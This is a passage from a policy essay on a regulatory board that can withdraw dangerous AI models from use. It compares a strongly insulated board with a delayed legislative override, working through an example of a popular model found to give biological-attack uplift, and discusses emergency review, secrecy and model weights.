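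Secrecy should also end when the reason for it does. A trick for getting round a model's safeguards is harmless once every developer has blocked it, while instructions for making a virus may stay dangerous for decades. When the board classifies a document, it could set a publication date and be required to justify any extension to a judge. The weakness is that the board would make the first classification itself, and officials who have made an embarrassing mistake would be tempted to hide it by classifying the records as dangerous.

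### When review has to come afterwards

A board that finds an attack under way can't wait for a hearing. The law can require a second body to approve the board's action, as the US Treasury must approve the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes. It can also let the board act alone and require a review soon afterwards, as Parliament would review a direction to the Bank of England.

Canada relied on review after the fact in February 2022, when the government used the Emergencies Act to clear truck drivers who were blockading Ottawa. Banks froze some protesters' accounts. The House of Commons approved the emergency a week after it began, and the government ended it two days later. The act also required a public inquiry, led by Judge Paul Rouleau, who concluded with some reluctance in 2023 that the government had met the legal test. In 2024 a federal court judge decided that it had not.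 By then the banks had unfrozen the accounts, so the ruling mattered mainly to governments considering the same step in future.

An emergency order against an AI model could expire after a few weeks and automatically trigger an inquiry with access to any secret evidence used to justify the order. If the order turned out to be groundless, the developer might deserve compensation. But a board that had to pay billions for a false alarm could become too timid to act, so the money should come from the government's general budget, not the board's.

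### A popular model, blocked

Suppose a law forbids any model that raises novices' success in a simulated biological attack by more than 10 percentage points. A board tests a model that 30 million people use, finds a rise of 18 points and orders its withdrawal. In polls, 65 per cent of voters object, and 55 per cent of legislators want the model back.

Under a strong shield, nobody can dismiss board members over a safety decision, and only a two-thirds vote of the legislature can change the board's powers or cancel its orders. Under a delayed public override, a simple majority can suspend an order for six months, but only after 60 days, a public hearing and a recorded vote.

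| Time | Strong shield | Delayed public override |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The developer switches the model off. | The developer switches the model off. |
| First week | The board publishes its reasons. The developer sues and starts work on better safeguards. | The board also shows its secret evidence to a committee of legislators. The developer sues, works on safeguards and lobbies for a vote. |
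| Day 30 | A court checks the board's reasons and procedure, and upholds the order. | The court does the same. |
| Day 60 | Legislators who want the model back fall short of two-thirds. | After a hearing, 55 per cent vote to suspend the order. The model returns, and the board's finding stays public. |
| Month 8 | The model stays off unless it has passed a new test. | The suspension ends. Legislators must vote again or let the order resume. |
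| Next election | Some candidates promise to abolish the board. | Voters can see how each legislator voted. |

Both arrangements give the developer two months to fix the model, and a fix would be the best result for nearly everybody. The developer has more reason to try under the strong shield, because it can't count on legislators to intervene on its behalf.

If the safeguards can't be fixed, the strong shield tends to keep safe models off the market, while the override tends to release dangerous ones. Imagine 100 disputes like this one, with the board right about the danger in 80. Under the strong shield, all 100 orders stand, so 20 safe models are blocked. Suppose that under the override, legislators wait, hear the evidence, and then suspend 90 per cent of the mistaken orders and 30 per cent of the justified ones. That frees 18 safe models and 24 dangerous ones. The override is then worth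 having only if wrongly blocking a model does at least a third more harm than wrongly releasing one, which is hard to believe when the danger is a biological attack.

The answer can change if the board is less accurate. If it is right in only 40 of the 100 disputes, the same legislators release 54 safe models and 12 dangerous ones, and the override is better unless a wrongful release does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block. It may well do that much harm if the danger is a mass killing, but probably not if the danger is a flaw that lets criminals steal a few thousand passwords. The board's decisions could therefore be harder to override when the danger is greater.

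These sums leave out how each arrangement changes people's behaviour beforehand. In the earlier example, a developer gained by spending $1 billion on safeguards if the chance of a lasting refusal was above 10 per cent. If the board refuses half the time, the chance stays above 10 per cent as long as the developer expects legislators to reverse fewer than 80 per cent of refusals. The board's credibility can therefore survive occasional overrides with little damage, but not routine ones. The board may also start approving popular models to avoid being overruled, and nobody would recognise those approvals as overrides.

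Strong insulation carries its own risk, because legislators who can't reverse an order may try to remove the people who made it or abolish the board itself. Canada's government tried to remove Coyne, the central bank's governor, when it had no formal power to direct the bank's policy. If a frustrated majority eventually gathered the two-thirds vote it needed, it could leave the country with no board to deal with the next dangerous model. An override lets legislators reverse a single order while leaving the board in place.

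American law would complicate both arrangements. The president could almost certainly dismiss the board's members, which would remove much of the board's strong protection. The Supreme Court also held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an official's decision by resolution unless the president signs it or two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. Congress could still give an AI override a fast track, as it did for agency rules in the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets the Senate reject a rule by simple majority without a filibuster. Congress overturned one rule this way before 2017 and has overturned dozens since, usually just after a new president took office. An AI override might follow the same pattern and depend more on who had won the last election than on the board's evidence.

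An override that expires also works only if the model stays on its developer's computers. If the developer published the weights during the six-month suspension, the order could resume afterward, but nobody could recall the copies. The law would have to bar the developer from publishing the weights during the override, so that legislators could restore access to the model without making their decision permanent.
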